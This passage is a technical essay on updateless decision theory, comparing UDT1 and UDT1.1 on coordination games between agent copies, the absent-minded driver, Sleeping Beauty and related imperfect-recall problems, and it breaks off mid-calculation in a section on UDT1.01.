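The remaining assumption brings back the coordination problem on a smaller scale. For any two observations, the agent must be certain that the action it will choose when considering one of them by itself is also part of the best joint plan for both. The numbered-copies game has two best plans, AB and BA, so each copy would have to be certain that the other, choosing alone, would follow the same plan. UDT1 gives the copies no way to agree on one.

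## Whether logical correlation alone can pick the right answer

The definition of UDT1 doesn't specify what probabilities M should contain, so the right M might let the copies agree without any new rule. Nesov thought so, and in 2010 he, McAllister and Dai argued about it on LessWrong. In Nesov's view, each copy could choose its own letter and treat the other copy as part of its surroundings, while M represented how the two letters were related.

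Dai had argued from symmetry that if S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, then S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Nesov rejected this step. If S(1) is A, then "S(1) = B" is false, and a false statement implies anything. The agent doesn't know which statement is false, so it has to work with probabilities, which depend on what M can prove with limited resources. Nesov saw no reason why these probabilities should be the same for 1 as for 2.

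### An M that wins the game

McAllister backed this up with an example, an M that makes four predictions with certainty.

| Copy | Output it supposes | History M predicts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B | $10 |
| 1 | B | B, B | $0 |
| 2 | A | A, A | $0 |
| 2 | B | A, B | $10 |

Copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, which wins the numbered-copies game. Each copy compares only its own two outputs, as UDT1 requires, so McAllister concluded that winning does not require UDT1.1.

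Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had picked the answers first and then defined M to give them. The same trick could make an agent choose any option in any problem, including the worst one. McAllister replied that he was only proving that such agents exist, and that Dai hadn't explained where M comes from either. But Dai had asked for an algorithm that would find the answer, and an M written by someone who already knows the answer doesn't help find it.

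### Three conditions on M

McAllister then tried to derive a winning M from conditions that don't mention winning. He set three conditions in addition to the basic requirement that M never predicts a history that contradicts the output the agent supposes.

- *Certainty*: for each input and output, M gives one history a probability of 1.
- *Accuracy*: the utility the agent expects from the output it returns is the utility it gets.
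- *Counterfactual accuracy*: take the outputs the program actually returns, change the output on a single input X to Y′, and leave its outputs on all other inputs alone. If E′ is the history that results, then M(X, Y′, E′) = 1.

An M that is certain makes four predictions in this game, each with two possibilities, so there are 16 candidates. McAllister went through the cases and found that every candidate either wins or breaks a condition.

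He was right, and a shorter argument shows it. Whichever letter a copy supposes it returns, it predicts the other copy's actual letter. Counterfactual accuracy ensures this when it supposes the letter it doesn't return. Accuracy ensures it when it supposes the letter it does return, because a wrong prediction about the other copy would mean a wrong prediction about the money. Each copy therefore holds the other's letter fixed and picks the opposite one, which is worth $10. Both copies can do this only if their letters differ. The only two of the 16 candidates that survive are McAllister's original example and its mirror image, in which copy 1 returns B and copy 2 returns A.

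Both kinds of accuracy are necessary because each rules out a different branch of Dai's argument. In one branch, each copy expects the other to match it, both take A, and both correctly expect to get nothing. This M is accurate about the actual outcome, but it wrongly predicts that copy 2 would have switched to B if copy 1 had. In the other branch, each copy expects the other to choose differently, and again both take A. This M is right about what would have happened if one copy had switched, but it predicted $10 and the copies got nothing.

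McAllister wasn't optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general, and they aren't enough in the game where a coin toss decides which of two instances chooses between $10 and $20. Suppose the agent takes $10 on both heads and tails. It is certain that its twin takes $10, and it believes that it would get nothing by switching to $20 alone. Both beliefs are correct, so the agent meets all three conditions, but it misses the better result. The conditions work in Dai's game because there, whenever neither copy can gain by changing its letter alone, the copies have already won.

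Dai asked whether the approach could handle players who want different things, which he regarded as the real aim. His example has two agents that are identical except for their preferences. Each chooses C or D. If they choose differently, the one that picks D gets 5 and the other gets 4. If they choose alike, both get nothing. He wanted a line of reasoning that leads to one of the two good outcomes here and also to the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma.

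If we let each agent use its own payoffs, McAllister's conditions permit both good outcomes in Dai's example. A tie-breaking rule would have to pick one, and so would favour one agent arbitrarily. The conditions do worse in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the twins sit in rooms numbered 1 and 2, so their inputs differ, and each cares only about her own money. Changing one twin's output doesn't change the other's, so each twin holds the other's choice fixed and defects. Only mutual defection meets the conditions. McAllister had said he wouldn't be surprised if counterfactual accuracy excluded every winning agent in some other game, and it does so in this one.

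### Who chooses between the two that survive?

Even in the numbered-copies game, two versions of M satisfy the conditions. Nesov asked which one the agent would have, and why M should be certain at all when nothing favours either version. McAllister thought the agent's builder could break the tie alphabetically.

Nesov replied that nobody gets to pick M's answers for a particular game, because M is a general procedure whose estimates change as it gets more computing time. M would be uncertain unless it could deduce what the other copy does, and Nesov didn't see how the description of the game made that possible.

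This is a good reply, because the builder in McAllister's answer chooses a policy, as UDT1.1 does. The two surviving versions of M correspond to the policies AB and BA. The builder compares them, finds a tie and takes the first in alphabetical order. Both copies inherit that choice, so they don't need to choose a policy themselves.

Nesov added that an uncertain M might still know something that slightly favors one answer, and that this might be enough to decide the matter.

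### A slight lean

Suppose M treats the two outputs as independent and assigns probability 0.6 to copy 1 returning A and 0.6 to copy 2 returning B. Copy 1 then values A at $6 and B at $4, as before, and returns A. Copy 2 does the same calculation with A and B swapped and returns B. Each expected $6 and gets $10. Nesov's tilt can be arbitrarily small. Probabilities of 0.501, for example, would lead to the same choices.

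Correlation contributes nothing to this success. Suppose that with probability c the other copy returns whatever letter copy 1 considers returning, and that otherwise it follows the lean. Returning A is then worth (1 − c) × $6 to copy 1, and returning B is worth (1 − c) × $4. At c = 0.9 these come to $0.60 and $0.40, so copy 1 still returns A, and the lean determines its choice in the same way for any c below 1.

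The lean must point to different letters for the two numbers, however.

| Letter M expects from copy 1 | Letter M expects from copy 2 | What the copies return | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A, B | $10 |
| B | A | B, A | $10 |
| A | A | B, B | $0 |
| B | B | A, A | $0 |

In the two losing rows, M's expectations are also wrong. If M corrected both expectations at once, it would only move from one losing row to the other.

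The copies run the same M, so they automatically share its biases. But an M that simply favours A, perhaps because it searches for proofs about A first, would expect both copies to choose A and would lose. To win, M would need a bias towards pairing 1 with A and 2 with B, perhaps because 1 and A each come first in their own lists.

That pairing wins Dai's game but, like any fixed habit, loses the variation in which Omega pays for matching answers. Winning both games requires a lean that depends on which pairs of letters Omega pays for. M would need to find those pairs, choose one, and predict that each copy will give its letter from that pair. UDT1.1 does this when it compares policies and breaks the tie. A lean of this kind is a tie-breaking rule whose result is written as a probability of 0.6 instead of an instruction.

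A lean based on experience is different. When two drivers meet at a junction, a traffic light shows green to one and red to the other, and each can rely on the other having the matching signal. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. One reply to *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a LessWrong post about games between copies, points out that in the known results on how players learn these equilibria, the signal is just the history of play. If copies numbered 1 had usually returned A in earlier games, M would have ordinary evidence for its lean. Dai's copies play only once and have no such history.

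### Renaming the options

The post itself is about a more basic difficulty with correlation. *Superrationality* is the idea that players who reason identically should each choose knowing that the others will reach the same conclusion. The post considers two games in which a player and her exact copy each pick heads or tails. In the first, both get one unit of utility if they pick the same side. The player knows that her copy will do whatever she does, picks heads because it comes first alphabetically, and wins.

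In the second case, she and her copy get the unit only if they pick different sides. Her copy will still do whatever she does, so her best option is to toss a coin, which wins half the time. If the copies' coins also land the same way, she loses whatever she chooses.

Yet the second game is the first with the labels "heads" and "tails" swapped for player 2, which turns a reward for matching into a reward for differing. Classical game theory treats the two as the same game. Superrational reasoning gives different answers, and the post claims that both are correct. It concludes that people should expect theories of this kind to be less tidy.

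One commenter called the result unusual and suggested describing it with category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving maps. Under this approach, two games are equivalent only if the renaming that links them preserves certain features, and this renaming doesn't. The post's author replied that this explained nothing, because it depends on which features one wants to preserve. If the right choice in the prisoner's dilemma had depended on sunspots, someone could equally have included sunspots among those features.

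There is some reason to care about the options' names when copies have the same input, because the program returns the same symbol for both. If their inputs differ, the program may return different symbols, and "The other copy will do the same as I do" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which options correspond.

In the numbered-copies game, suppose we rename copy 2's options and break ties alphabetically.

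| | Original names | Copy 2's options renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Omega pays for | Different letters | The same letter |
| UDT1, if each copy is sure the other returns the same letter | Both return A and get $0 | Both return A and get $10 |
| UDT1.1 | Chooses AB and gets $10 | Chooses AA and gets $10 |

UDT1.1 doesn't need to know which options correspond. Renaming the options changes which policies earn the money, but the agent checks what each policy earns before it chooses. UDT1.1 still doesn't help the player with the pennies win the second game. She and her copy have the same input, so her only policies are "heads" and "tails", and both lose.

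Another reply to the post proposed giving the players visible numbers, so that player 1 could take option 1 and player 2 could take option 2. The author answered that twins in a prisoner's dilemma would then no longer have to act alike either. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on correlation alone, because the different inputs that let the players win Dai's game also remove the guarantee that the twins will cooperate.

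A commenter who worked on distributed computing recognised the two penny games as standard problems in his field, agreement and symmetry-breaking, which are not equivalent when processes can't communicate. If the copies can exchange messages and toss independent coins, they can usually break the symmetry. Each tosses a coin n times, writes the results as a number and sends it to the other. The copy with the smaller number then answers 0 and the other answers 1. The chance of success is at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is over 99.9% for ten tosses. But the tosses only give the copies different numbers, which Dai's copies already get from Omega. The copies succeed because both already follow the same policy, that the copy with the smaller number answers 0.

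### Two readings of "if the agent returns A"

How much correlation can do also depends on how M interprets its suppositions. With a *logical counterfactual*, the agent imagines changing its program's output and everything that depends on that output, while holding the rest fixed. McAllister's counterfactual accuracy is a condition of this sort. With a *conditional probability*, the agent asks how likely each history is given that the program returns A. This takes into account everything the output is evidence about, including things that don't depend on the output.

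Yudkowsky and Soares use the counterfactual reading, while Dai seems to prefer the other. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Soares's recollection that Dai hoped for an approach based on "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution".

Another LessWrong post, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues for using conditional probabilities. Real agents can't carry out UDT exactly, so they approximate it with shortcuts. Two agents will probably use different shortcuts, so their programs will differ. If one agent imagines changing its own output, the other's output doesn't change, and defecting gives a better result. The outputs are still correlated because both agents are trying to do what the ideal theory recommends, so an agent that uses conditional probabilities can cooperate.

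The payoffs in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the dilemma show how little similarity this takes. Suppose each twin independently does what the ideal theory recommends with probability 0.9, and the agent initially thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either choice. The twins then act alike with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. By conditional probability, the choices are worth

cooperate: 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000

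defect: 0.18 × $1,001,000 + 0.82 × $1,000 = $181,000.

Cooperating has the higher expected value as long as each twin follows the ideal theory more than about 51.6% of the time. But with a logical counterfactual, the twin's probability of cooperating is the same whatever the agent supposes, so defecting is always worth $1,000 more than cooperating.

Someone who prefers counterfactuals could say that the twins *might* be running exactly the same approximation. The post's answer is that there are so many ways to approximate a theory, probably infinitely many, that the chance is too small to matter. Whether the chance is too small depends on the stakes. If m is the probability that the programs are identical, cooperating gains $999,000 with probability m and loses $1,000 otherwise, so it is the better choice once m exceeds one in a thousand. In the standard version Dai quotes, mutual cooperation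 gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. The threshold for m is then between one third and one half, depending on how likely a twin with a different program is to cooperate.

The post also concludes that two rough approximators would fail to cooperate if each reasoned as though it were the ideal agent, because each would expect the other to cooperate on those grounds and would then defect. A commenter objected that the whole argument treats diagrams of logical dependence too strictly. On this view, people draw the diagrams to predict what will happen when they decide, and different agents may find different diagrams useful. An agent could therefore draw an arrow from its own choice to that of a close approximation. But someone would then have to specify how close the approximation must be, which the diagram no longer settles.

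With conditional probabilities, the twins' choices are correlated only while the agent is unsure what the ideal theory recommends. Once the agent knows, it learns nothing more about its twin from its own choice, and defecting is again worth $1,000 more than cooperating.

An agent also has difficulty learning what would follow from an action it never takes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates this with an agent that outputs 5 or 10 and whose utility is the number it outputs. The agent uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. As long as the agent outputs 5, it never observes the result of outputting 10, so it may never correct a mistaken belief that 10 is worse.

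In the numbered-copies game, conditioning can remove a difference in M's probabilities that would have helped the copies coordinate. Suppose M assigns a probability of 0.9 to AB and 0.1 to BA, so the copies are certain to return different letters. AB then has probability 1 if copy 1 returns A, and BA has probability 1 if it returns B. Both letters are worth $10, so the 0.9 makes no difference. Copy 2 finds the same tie, and if both copies break ties alphabetically, they both return A and get nothing.

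An agent with the same beliefs does better if it uses logical counterfactuals and treats neither output as depending on the other. Copy 1 holds fixed its 90% expectation that copy 2 returns B, so it values A at $9 and B at $1. Copy 2 values B at $9 and A at $1, so copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and they win. (If M allowed some chance of a match, split equally between AA and BB, the lean would again decide the choice under conditional probabilities.) The reading that helps rough copies cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma therefore does worse here.

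*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues for conditional probabilities, but not for going back to UDT1. It defines both readings within UDT1.1, as ways of evaluating whole policies. For dilemmas in which the two players face different situations, it suggests that ideal agents could cooperate, even with logical counterfactuals, by not updating on which side they are playing. Each would adopt the policy "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate".

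## When deciding one action at a time reaches the best policy

Copies that share all their preferences have an easier task than the twins in a prisoner's dilemma, because the best plan for one is also best for the other. Economists and game theorists have studied this task for decades under other names. Some of their theorems identify games in which players who choose separately will find the best joint plan, and others explain how such players can fail to find it.

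### Copies as a team

Eight years before he published the numbered-copies game, Dai (2002) ran into a similar problem on a mailing list. Two copies of one person each choose an option, and their choices together determine which prizes (televisions or a stereo) the person wins. Dai first got a bad answer by considering only which copy he was likely to be. He then realised he had forgotten to apply game theory, which he needed because the copies' decisions interact, even though the copies have the same preferences.

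We can model UDT as a game in which each input is a separate player who chooses the output for that input. All the players receive the same payoff, the value of the whole policy under the prior, so this is a *common-payoff game*. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only her own. Here, it is a locally optimal policy, one that no change at a single input would improve. A globally optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

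Every globally optimal policy is locally optimal, because changing one output produces another policy, and no policy beats the best one. But a locally optimal policy may not be globally optimal. In the coin game, taking $10 on both heads and tails is only locally optimal. It would still be locally optimal if the better prize were $20,000 instead of $20, so there is no limit to how much the agent can miss out on. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) makes the same point about a standard method of planning for teams, which improves one member's plan at a time while holding the others fixed. The method always reaches a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the best joint plan.

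McAllister's three conditions on M also amount to a Nash equilibrium. They were enough to reach a best policy in the numbered-copies game because the only equilibria that don't involve randomising, AB and BA, are both globally optimal.

Randomising adds a worse equilibrium. If copy 1 returns A with probability r and copy 2 independently returns A with probability s, each gets on average

$10 × [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s] = $10 × (r + s − 2rs).

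When s is 1/2, this equals $5 whatever r is, and the same holds with the copies swapped. So neither copy can gain by switching away from the half-and-half mixture if the other keeps to it.

| Copy 1 returns A with probability | Copy 2 returns A with probability | Each copy gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $5.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | $5.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $4.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $5.20 |
| 1 | 0 | $10.00 |

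The copies escape only if both of them move, and in opposite directions.

### Games in which separate choices are enough

Separate choices work best when the value of a policy is a sum of independent contributions, one from each input. The best output on one input then doesn't depend on the output on any other, so the agent can find the best policy one input at a time. This can still fail if M overestimates the correlation between the outputs. Suppose returning A on input 1 adds $1 to a shared total, returning B on input 2 adds $5, and nothing else pays. The best policy is AB, worth $6. If each copy is sure the other will match it, each compares AA, worth $1, with BB, worth $5, and returns B. They get $5, and their belief that they would match turns out to be true.

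The economist Roy Radner found a much broader class of games in *Team Decision Problems* (1962). The members of his teams have different information and choose quantities, such as how much to produce. In every state of the world, the payoff is a concave and differentiable function of all their decisions taken together. A function is *concave* if a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph, so it has no separate peaks, and *differentiable* if its graph has no creases. With such payoffs, and under some technical conditions, any plan that no member can improve alone is the best plan for the team.

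For example, suppose two members choose numbers x and y, and the payoff is 10 − (x − y)² − (x − 1)². If y is 0, the best x is 1/2. The best y is then 1/2, the best x after that is 3/4, and so on. Only at x = y = 1 can neither member improve the result alone, and there the payoff reaches its maximum of 10.

Deciding one action at a time can stop short of the best policy if the payoff function has a crease, where its slope changes abruptly. Suppose that two people have to lift a table, each choosing an effort between 0 and 1, and the payoff is ten times the smaller effort. This function is concave, but if neither person is lifting, neither gains by starting alone, although they would get 10 if both lifted as hard as they could.

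Concavity fails in Dai's game because AB and BA are worth $10 each, but the half-and-half mixture of them is worth only $5. It also fails whenever there are two good ways to coordinate and mixing them causes failures to coordinate, so Radner's theorem doesn't help with the games that cause the most trouble for UDT1.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons et al., 2022) drops concavity but requires interchangeable members to use the same strategy, which may be random. It proves that if no small change to this shared strategy would improve the result, no member can improve it by deviating alone, however far she deviates. The payoff is a straight-line function of any one member's probabilities, so if a large deviation by her would help, a small one in the same direction would too. A small shift in that direction by everyone interchangeable with her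 would then also help, because to a first approximation the gains add up.

The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but not the best joint plan. If Dai's copies ignore their numbers and share one strategy, their best strategy is the half-and-half mixture, worth $5. Emmons and co-authors identify broad classes of games where such a mixed optimum is unstable if members can change their strategies at the same time but in different ways, as when one copy moves to 0.6 and the other to 0.4.

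Players can sometimes escape a poor equilibrium by playing practice rounds. Suppose that in each round, one randomly chosen player may switch to a random action while everyone else repeats their last action. The chance that she switches falls exponentially as the last round's payoff rises. In the long run, the share of rounds spent on each combination of actions is proportional to e^(αU), where U is the combination's payoff and α measures the players' reluctance to leave a good result. With α = 0.5 per dollar, the two instances in the coin game would both take $20 in about 99.3% of rounds.

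A large α makes the best result more likely, but it makes switching so rare that the players may take a very long time to reach that result. Dai's copies also play only once. They could each simulate the rehearsals, but they would have to use the same random numbers to be sure of reaching the same result. They would then be choosing a joint policy by a calculation that doesn't depend on the number each copy was assigned, much as UDT1.1 does.

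### When the players see the payoffs imperfectly

Two players with the same preferences may still have slightly different information about what their options are worth. In *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, a LessWrong post, each player chooses X or Y. They get 1 if both choose X, u if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. The value of u lies between 0 and 2, and each player sees only her own slightly inaccurate reading of u.

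If both players choose Y whenever their reading is above 1, they may choose differently when u is very close to 1, because their readings may fall on opposite sides of it. The post proves that if the players choose independently given their readings, any plan must fall at least half a unit short of the best possible result, on average, for some u. As u rises from 0 to 2, the probability that player 1 chooses Y changes continuously. If this probability is at least 1/2 when u is 0, the players average at most 0.5 there instead of 1. If it is at most 1/2 when u is 2, they average at most 1.5 there instead of 2. Otherwise, it equals 1/2 for some u in between, where the players match only half the time.

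The players can do better if they both see the same random number. Each has a threshold that rises smoothly with her reading, and she chooses Y if her threshold is above the random number. Their thresholds will be close together, so they choose differently only if the number falls in the small gap between them. As the readings become more accurate, the shortfall tends to zero for every u.

Readers of the post objected that the players don't need randomness if they have a prior over u and nobody chooses u to defeat the plan, since a fixed rule then does as well on average. The objection is fair, and it applies to UDT, which ranks policies by their average value under a prior. The proof still matters for an agent that wants a guarantee for every possible u. It also illustrates why local reasoning is hard to repair, because the best joint plan switches abruptly from one option to the other as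 u passes 1.

### The absent-minded driver

So far every instance has had a different input. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a case where one agent receives the same input twice. A driver's road has two junctions that look alike, and at the second he won't remember passing the first. He gets $0 if he exits at the first, $4 if he exits at the second and $1 if he passes both.

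If he continues with probability p at each junction, the drive is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3, or about $1.33. Without randomising, he can get only $0 by always exiting or $1 by always continuing. Tossing one coin before he leaves and obeying it at both junctions wouldn't help, since he would never exit at the second.

The puzzle begins when he reaches a junction. If he is following the best plan, he always reaches the first and reaches the second two times out of three. It therefore seems reasonable to assign probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. Suppose he now reconsiders p, both for this junction and for any later one. The rest of the drive is worth 4p − 3p² from the first junction and 4 − 3p from the second. Keeping p at 2/3 therefore seems worth

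0.6 × $1.33 + 0.4 × $2 = $1.60,

and lowering it to 1/3 seems worth

0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $3 = $1.80.

He wants to change his plan, although he knew before setting out that the new plan was worth only $1. Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that someone with imperfect recall may want to abandon his best plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reject this calculation. The driver at a junction can decide only what to do there, and he should hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed, even though he knows that he would reason the same way at both. If he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, his options here are worth

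continue: 0.6 × (1/3 × $4 + 2/3 × $1) + 0.4 × $1 = $1.60

exit: 0.6 × $0 + 0.4 × $4 = $1.60.

He has no reason to leave the plan. If he normally continued with a probability below 2/3, he would prefer to continue, and if he normally continued with a higher probability, he would prefer to exit, so 2/3 is the only stable probability. Piccione and Rubinstein had also considered this approach and proved that a best plan always passes the test.

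None of this helps the case for UDT1.1. Both junctions give the driver the same input, so a policy is an output for that one input. UDT1 and UDT1.1 therefore use the prior to compare the same options, and both choose p = 2/3. The output has to be a probability that the driver gives to a randomising device, because a deterministic program would return the same action at both junctions. Leaving the input unread until he has chosen a policy wouldn't change anything.

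### Globally optimal policies and causal decision theory

Jessica Taylor later proved a general result of this kind for UDT, though *Buridan's ass in coordination games* acknowledges that the paper that introduced the driver already contained it. Her version uses the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), under which an agent weights each situation it might be in by the expected number of times an instance with its observation would be in that situation. SIA gives the driver his 3/5 and 2/5.

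The result concerns an agent with no memory, whose action depends only on its current observation. The agent has a correct model of its environment, and the expected number of steps is finite. If its policy is globally optimal, every action the agent might take under that policy is also best according to causal decision theory with SIA probabilities, with the rest of the policy held fixed.

This works because a CDT agent with SIA probabilities gives situations the same relative weights as they have in the policy's prior value. Suppose the agent becomes slightly more likely to take some action on a particular observation. The change in the policy's prior value is a sum over all the situations with that observation. Each situation contributes the expected number of times the agent is in it, multiplied by what the agent would gain from taking the action there once. The CDT agent calculates the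 same sum, up to a constant. If it expected a gain from an action, making that action slightly more likely would improve the policy, which is impossible if the policy is already the best.

A policy can pass this test without being the best policy. Suppose we change the driver's payoffs to $1 for the first exit, $0 for the second and $2 for passing both. He should always continue. But if his policy is always to exit, he is certain that he is at the first junction. He expects that if he continued, he would exit at the second and get nothing, so he exits for $1. UDT1 avoids this because changing the output for this input changes it at both junctions. The agent therefore compares $1 with $2 and continues.

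Aumann, Hart and Perry give an example where the test also makes a worse policy look better than the best one. A driver faces three identical junctions. Exiting pays $7 at the first, $0 at the second and $22 at the third, and passing all three pays $2. Always exiting is the best plan, worth $7. Continuing with probability 1/2 also passes the test but is worth only $6.50 at the start. But at a junction, the driver gives extra weight to the later ones and values this second plan at $7.14. Aumann, Hart and Perry answer that he can coordinate his choices only before he sets out, so he should adopt the plan worth $7 then. UDT also recommends this plan at every junction, since it always values plans from the start.

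### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

Agents that update can still choose well in these games, but only if their beliefs suit their decision theory. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows this with examples like the Sleeping Beauty problem. Someone tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory after the first waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses Left or Right. Left pays $5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 at each waking if it landed tails. Always choosing Left has an expected value of $2.50 under the prior, compared with $2 for always choosing Right.

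On waking, a *thirder* assigns heads a probability of 1/3, because over many repetitions one waking in three would follow heads. A *halfer* stays at 1/2. Under CDT, Beauty counts only the prize from this waking. Under EDT, she counts both prizes on tails, since her choice now is evidence that she chooses the same way at the other waking. The table also shows a version in which the prize for heads is $3, which makes Right the better policy.

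| Beauty's beliefs and theory | Heads prize $5: Left / Right | Heads prize $3: Left / Right |
|---|---|---|
| Prior value of the policy | $2.50 / $2.00 | $1.50 / $2.00 |
| Thirder with CDT | $1.67 / $1.33 | $1.00 / $1.33 |
| Thirder with EDT | $1.67 / $2.67 (wrong) | $1.00 / $2.67 |
| Halfer with CDT | $2.50 / $1.00 | $1.50 / $1.00 (wrong) |
| Halfer with EDT | $2.50 / $2.00 | $1.50 / $2.00 |

A thirder who follows EDT counts the extra waking twice, once in her probabilities and once in the prize, while a halfer who follows CDT doesn't count it at all. The driver who wanted to lower p to 1/3 also double-counted. His probability of being at the second junction already reflected how often he gets there, and he then also included the effect of his choice on the later junction.

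Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Can De Se Choice Be Ex Ante Reasonable in Games of Imperfect Recall?*, reach a similar conclusion for games in general. The policy that is best from the start is always acceptable to an agent that combines CDT with a generalised form of thirding, and to one that combines EDT with a generalised form of halving. Other policies may be acceptable to these agents too, so neither combination guarantees the best result.

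*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) defines an equilibrium for each of the two combinations and proves that they coincide in games where no player can receive the same input twice in one run. Dai's game is one of these, since each copy's number occurs only once, so the half-and-half mixture is an equilibrium under both, even though it pays only $5. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that every game with imperfect recall has at least one equilibrium of the CDT kind, so there is always a stable policy for an agent of that kind, though it may be a poor one.

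Even a halfer who follows EDT goes wrong if she treats her choice on one input as evidence of her choice on another. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* has an example where, by the prior, Left is worth (2/3) × 3 and Right is worth (1/3) × 2 × 2. We can get these values from three equally likely cases, in which Beauty wakes only in a red room, only in a blue room, or once in each. Left pays $3 if she wakes only once, and Right pays $2 at each waking if she wakes in both rooms.

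Suppose she wakes in the red room. She rules out the case in which she wakes only in the blue room, so the two remaining cases each have probability 1/2. Left is worth $1.50. If she assumes that she would make the same choice in the blue room, Right is worth 1/2 × $4 = $2. She therefore chooses Right, and would do so in the blue room for the same reason, even though Left is the better policy.

A UDT1 agent that makes the same assumption keeps the blue-only case in its calculation. It values Left at $2 and Right at $1.33, so it chooses Left. Not updating is enough to correct the mistake here, and the agent can read the colour of the room before it chooses.

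### A disputed button game

A LessWrong contributor proposed a version of UDT for players who aren't copies. If all the players have the same utility function, the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium and gives them all the highest expected utility they could get. Each player can then follow her part without proving anything about the other players' programs. If there are several best equilibria, she picks the simplest. A critic replied that this works only if the others do the same, because if they have already settled on something else, following the best joint policy alone may make things worse. The contributor accepted that the players would be justified in assuming that the others follow UDT, which is a weaker claim than that they don't need the assumption.

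He also described a game that he thought only UDT1.1 can solve. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ.

| | The other obeys | The other disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | $500 each | $100 each |
| Disobey | $100 each | $0 |

Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so a player who holds the other's choice fixed will obey. Correlation barely affects this. Let q be the probability that the other obeys if this player obeys, and let r be the probability that the other obeys if this player disobeys. The two choices are worth

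obey: $100 + $400q

disobey: $100r.

Obeying is worth at least $100 and disobeying at most $100. They tie only if q is 0 and r is 1, which means the player is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does. Otherwise, UDT1 obeys.

The proponent had in mind a version of UDT1 that uses proofs instead of probabilities. It looks for theorems of the form "if every instance told to press button 1 does so, the utility will be 500". It can't prove such a theorem here because the utility also depends on instances that receive the other instruction. UDT1.1 can prove that everyone gets $500 if all instances obey whatever instruction they receive. His claim is correct for a UDT1 agent that needs to prove the exact utility of each action. But if the agent can also use bounds, it only has to prove that obeying yields at least $100 and disobeying at most $100. The button game shows a weakness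 in one way of implementing UDT1, and the agent can overcome that weakness without setting its instruction aside.

He had a better example in a variation on Dai's game in which both copies prefer AB to BA. Suppose that AB pays each copy $12 and BA pays each $10, so the best policies are no longer tied. If M treats the copies' outputs as independent and gives each letter a probability of 1/2, copy 1 values A at $6 and B at $5, while copy 2 values B at $6 and A at $5, so they return AB and get $12 each. But if M is 90% sure that copy 1 will return B and 90% sure that copy 2 will return A, copy 1 values A at $1.20 and B at $9. It returns B, copy 2 returns A, and they get $10 each. UDT1 can find the better policy here, but only UDT1.1 is certain to.

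### Planning for a player who forgets

Recent work on imperfect recall also replaces separate choices with a joint plan. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) studies zero-sum games between two sides in which a player on one side forgets things. Such a player is equivalent to a team whose members agree on a strategy beforehand but can't share everything they see during play.

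The paper replaces the forgetful player with one who has a perfect memory but uses only the information that the original player would never forget. At each turn, the new player chooses an action for every *information set* (group of situations the original can't tell apart) that the original might be in. The new player then uses the plan so far and its visible results to narrow down the possible situations. The paper proves that the new game is strategically equivalent to the old one.

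UDT1.1 similarly assigns an output to every input, but it does so all at once, while the player with perfect memory plans in stages, using whatever the whole team knows. In the numbered-copies game, for example, the copies could both read the rules and then plan only for their two possible numbers. Planning in stages suits ordinary games, where later information about the play doesn't change what the team should have planned. In counterfactual mugging, it would bring back the original problem, because a player who took into account that the coin landed tails would refuse to pay.

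### How UDT1.01 approximates a policy choice

In *UDT1.01*, a 2024 sequence of posts, the pseudonymous Diffractor looks for an updateless agent that a computer could run. Comparing every policy takes far too long, so Diffractor asks in which environments an agent can choose actions separately and still do reasonably well.

In the most general environment, the probability of the agent's next observation may depend in any way on its entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. Diffractor considers only *locally affine* environments, where the probability of each next observation is, at every point, a constant plus a weighted sum of the policy's action probabilities. Changing an action in one situation then changes the observation probabilities in another by the same amount, whatever the policy does elsewhere.

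This lets us define the *influence* of one situation on another. Suppose that switching an action in situation X changes the probability of what follows situation Y by 3 percentage points, and that Y itself has a probability of 0.1. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the effect through Y on the agent's overall expected utility is at most about 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003. If X has a probability much higher than 0.003, and its influence on other situations is similarly small, the ordinary consequences of acting in X will usually matter most. The agent can then come close to the best policy by considering only what its action does in X. But in counterfactual mugging, the agent's answer on tails determines what happens on heads, so the agent has to include that influence.

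Locally affine probabilities are still not enough to make separate choices optimal, as Diffractor shows with the *surprise game*. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent chooses to fight. The policy is worth

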